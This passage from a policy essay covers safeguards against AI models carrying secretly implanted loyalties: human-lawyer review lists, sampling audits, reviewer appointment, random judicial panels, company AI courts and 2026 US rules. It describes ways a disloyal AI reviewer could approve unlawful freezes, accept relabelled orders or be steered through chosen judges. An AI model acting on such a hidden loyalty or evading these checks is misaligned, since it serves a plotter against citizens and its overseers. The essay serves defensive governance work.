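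The logs also help to deter attackers. Someone has to implant a secret loyalty, and if investigators can identify him, he can be dismissed and prosecuted. Once he is gone, the developer can retrain the models with more confidence, whereas an accidental goal may come back in the next training run because there is no culprit to remove. Deterrence works best on engineers, contractors and officials with careers to lose. It works less well on a foreign state, which can recruit somebody else and whose hackers may be hard to remove from a network.

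However, the person a model favours may not be the one who implanted the loyalty. The deputy minister could have someone train the reviewer to favour a rival, then arrange for auditors to discover it so that the rival loses his job. Before they accuse anyone, investigators therefore need reliable records of training and approvals to establish whether the beneficiary was involved.

### What human lawyers should decide

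A disloyal reviewer will never send a human lawyer the orders that matter, so the ministry needs a fixed list of orders that always go to one. The list would cover any order to freeze a political party's money, detain someone without charge or postpone a vote, regardless of either model's assessment. The banks' software would enforce the rule for freezes by rejecting any freeze on a party's accounts that lacked the lawyer's signature.

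In the earlier example, the ministry issues about 300 such orders a year, little more than one each working day, so a small panel of lawyers could review them. The lawyers would need their own access to court records, and they should form a view before they read the AI reviewer's opinion, since a polished opinion could sway them too. The deputy minister might bribe or threaten a lawyer, but he would not know which one would get his order, and any lawyer he approached could report him to the police. This would restore some of his uncertainty about who will refuse.

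The lawyers could also re-examine a random sample of the approvals that only the models had reviewed. Sampling is a weak way to find a few unlawful orders among many lawful ones. If the ministry issues 20,000 orders a year, the chance that the sample includes at least one unlawful approval is as follows.

| Orders the lawyers re-examine | Chance of finding one if 5 are unlawful | Chance of finding one if 20 are unlawful |
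|---|---|---|
| 400 (2%) | 10% | 33% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 41% | 88% |
| 7,400 (37%) | 90% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the lawyers recognise every unlawful order they read, so the true chances are lower. A sample of 400 is still useful because it can catch orders that avoid the list. For example, the executor might describe a freeze as a "technical delay", and a disloyal reviewer would accept the label. Neither model should know in advance which approvals the lawyers will read, and the ministry should not draw the sample.

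Some emergency freezes can't wait for a human lawyer. If the police learn at midnight that a group is about to pay for explosives, they need to freeze its money within minutes. The ministry could let a freeze take effect at once with the AI reviewer's approval and lapse after 24 hours unless a human lawyer confirms it. The deputy minister could then use his invented riots to freeze accounts for only one day. To stop him from declaring a new emergency every evening, the ministry could require a human lawyer's advance approval for a second freeze on the same accounts and for any freeze on money that a court had already released.

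A temporary order is suitable only if someone can undo the harm it does. A party can recover its money but not the lost day of its campaign. Nobody can reverse a killing by an armed drone or, in many cases, the deportation of a refugee. For those orders, the government has to accept either some delay or no human check.

### Who should appoint the reviewer?

Neither the deputy minister nor anyone who reports to him should choose the reviewer. Letting the minister choose it would protect against the deputy but not against the minister. A cross-party parliamentary committee or the courts would be more independent of both. Forethought recommends sharing information about powerful AI systems with representatives of all major parties. The same reasoning supports giving a say in this appointment to the opposition, whose accounts are among those a disloyal reviewer would help to freeze.

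The power to update the reviewer matters as much as the power to appoint it, because anyone who can replace the model can undo a careful appointment. In one arrangement, the committee would choose the supplier, the supplier would prepare new versions, and the custodian would install a version only after an auditor had compared its decisions with those of the old one. No office could then change the reviewer alone. The committee should also set the end of the reviewer's term in advance, so that a government cannot dismiss the reviewer right after it blocks an order.

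The lawyers who grade the models' answers need similar protection. A professional body could draw a separate panel for each model and keep the panelists' names from the ministry. The deputy minister would not know whom to pressure, and a panel with an unusual view of emergency powers would influence only one of the two models.

### Who decides what the law means?

Even a well-chosen reviewer needs an authority to follow when the law is disputed. In the United States, the president's official interpretations of the law bind the whole executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues explain in *Law-Following AI* that the president usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who passes it on to the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of government lawyers. The paper leaves open whether Congress would intrude on the president's authority by requiring agencies to use AI agents that sometimes refused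 to follow such an interpretation.

If the reviewer must accept every official interpretation of the law, a president can get an order approved by issuing a favourable interpretation, without needing a secret loyalty. But if the reviewer may reject official interpretations, a company's product can overrule the legal judgement of an elected president. As a possible compromise, the reviewer could apply official interpretations only if the government has published them, and send an order to a human lawyer when an interpretation conflicts with a court ruling. A president could still publish a bad interpretation, but his opponents could then challenge it in court. It is uncertain whether the US Constitution would allow even this compromise.

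A plotter could also reach both models through the courts, without changing either model's weights, if one district judge's rulings steered every law-following agent and the plotter could choose that judge. This is another reason to use the randomly drawn panels that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in *Law-Following AI*. They note that Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because those decisions need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

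Suppose one judge in ten would support the plotter. If he can choose the judge, he wins every time. A random draw of a single judge cuts this to 10%, and a majority on a random panel of three to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The calculation treats the judges as independent, and they may not be if one president appointed most of them. A panel would also take longer to assemble than a single judge, so the models would need an interim rule, such as following the last settled interpretation.

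Forethought considers a more general version of this problem, in which developers train AI systems to predict how a special committee would interpret their rules. If powerful systems deferred to the committee completely, the committee could stage a coup. A supreme court does not have that power today, because soldiers would probably ignore a ruling that gave it control of the government. Forethought's more promising variant has the models predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. But each model then has to judge whether the members meet that condition, and a controller could train both models to make that judgement in his favour.

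### Courts inside AI companies

The rules that AI companies write for their models also need interpretation. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, describe Anthropic's document for its Claude models as 80 pages of moral philosophy, with vague phrases such as "overwhelming" evidence. They propose that each company set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. Users would flag answers they thought broke the rules, an AI system would sort the complaints, and the court would choose a few difficult cases. Members of the public could submit arguments. The company would then use the court's published opinions to train the next model, and current models could consult them while working.

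Darmon and Reed put the court inside the company because of the limits they saw in Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. By their account, Meta could ignore the board's recommendations, and the board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. Its rulings applied only to nearly identical posts. A ruling that changes how a model reasons could affect millions of conversations, but only the company can make that change.

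That reach is also a danger for the ministry. If one company supplied both models, the same few employees would shape how both understood their duties. Anyone able to edit the opinions the models consult could influence both at once, without training either. The system that sorts complaints could also keep certain cases from the judges. Darmon and Reed do not discuss secret loyalties, but some features of their plan would help guard against such loyalties. Because the company would publish the court's reasoning, outsiders could notice a slant towards one person, which they can't do when a few staff settle such questions in private.

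Darmon and Reed allow for outside members, government officials or even elected judges later. Outside members seem necessary from the beginning for rules that govern a ministry's executor and reviewer. The company would still have to do the training, but an outside member could check whether the new model followed the ruling.

### What the laws and accords of 2026 require

Few of these measures are legal duties yet. Illinois went further than other US states in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to hire independent auditors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A contractor who adapts the ministry's models would probably be too small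 for the law to cover.

The duties that Levi and colleagues list don't include testing for hidden loyalties. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Freezing a party's accounts before an election would almost never qualify. If the developer's chief executive had implanted the loyalty, a secretly loyal model might not be evading its developer's control.

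The most relevant duty requires developers to publish their practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly specified changes by "internal or external parties". This could cover an engineer who alters a model without permission, but it less clearly covers an executive who has the authority to give permission.

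The audits may not go deep either. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they confirm that companies comply with their own standards. If a developer promised in its published framework to test for secret loyalties, the auditor would check that it had done so, so a ministry could ask its suppliers to add that promise. The law also protects employees who report violations. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help investigators who discover a loyalty late.

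The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it is one page long and that the president called the approach "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

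The board committee could help against a disloyal chief executive, because the auditors could report to it instead of to him. But none of the four commitments mentions hidden loyalties. In the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", but a model that secretly serves the chief executive is behaving as he intended. The companies also agreed to monitor "alignment", which could include searching for secret loyalties, but only if they choose to read it that way.

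Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. This leaves no central auditor for someone to capture, but it also lets each company choose an undemanding auditor, and the executor's developer and the reviewer's developer could hire the same firm.

A legislature could void an AI executor's gravest orders unless the executor and its reviewer have separate suppliers and custodians. This would add to a rule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in *Law-Following AI*, under which Congress could declare any official action by an AI agent void unless someone had shown, before the agent went into service, that it follows the law. If the bank officer on duty that night found that the two models shared a supplier or custodian, she could then refuse the freeze without having to decide whether the reviewer's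 opinion was right.
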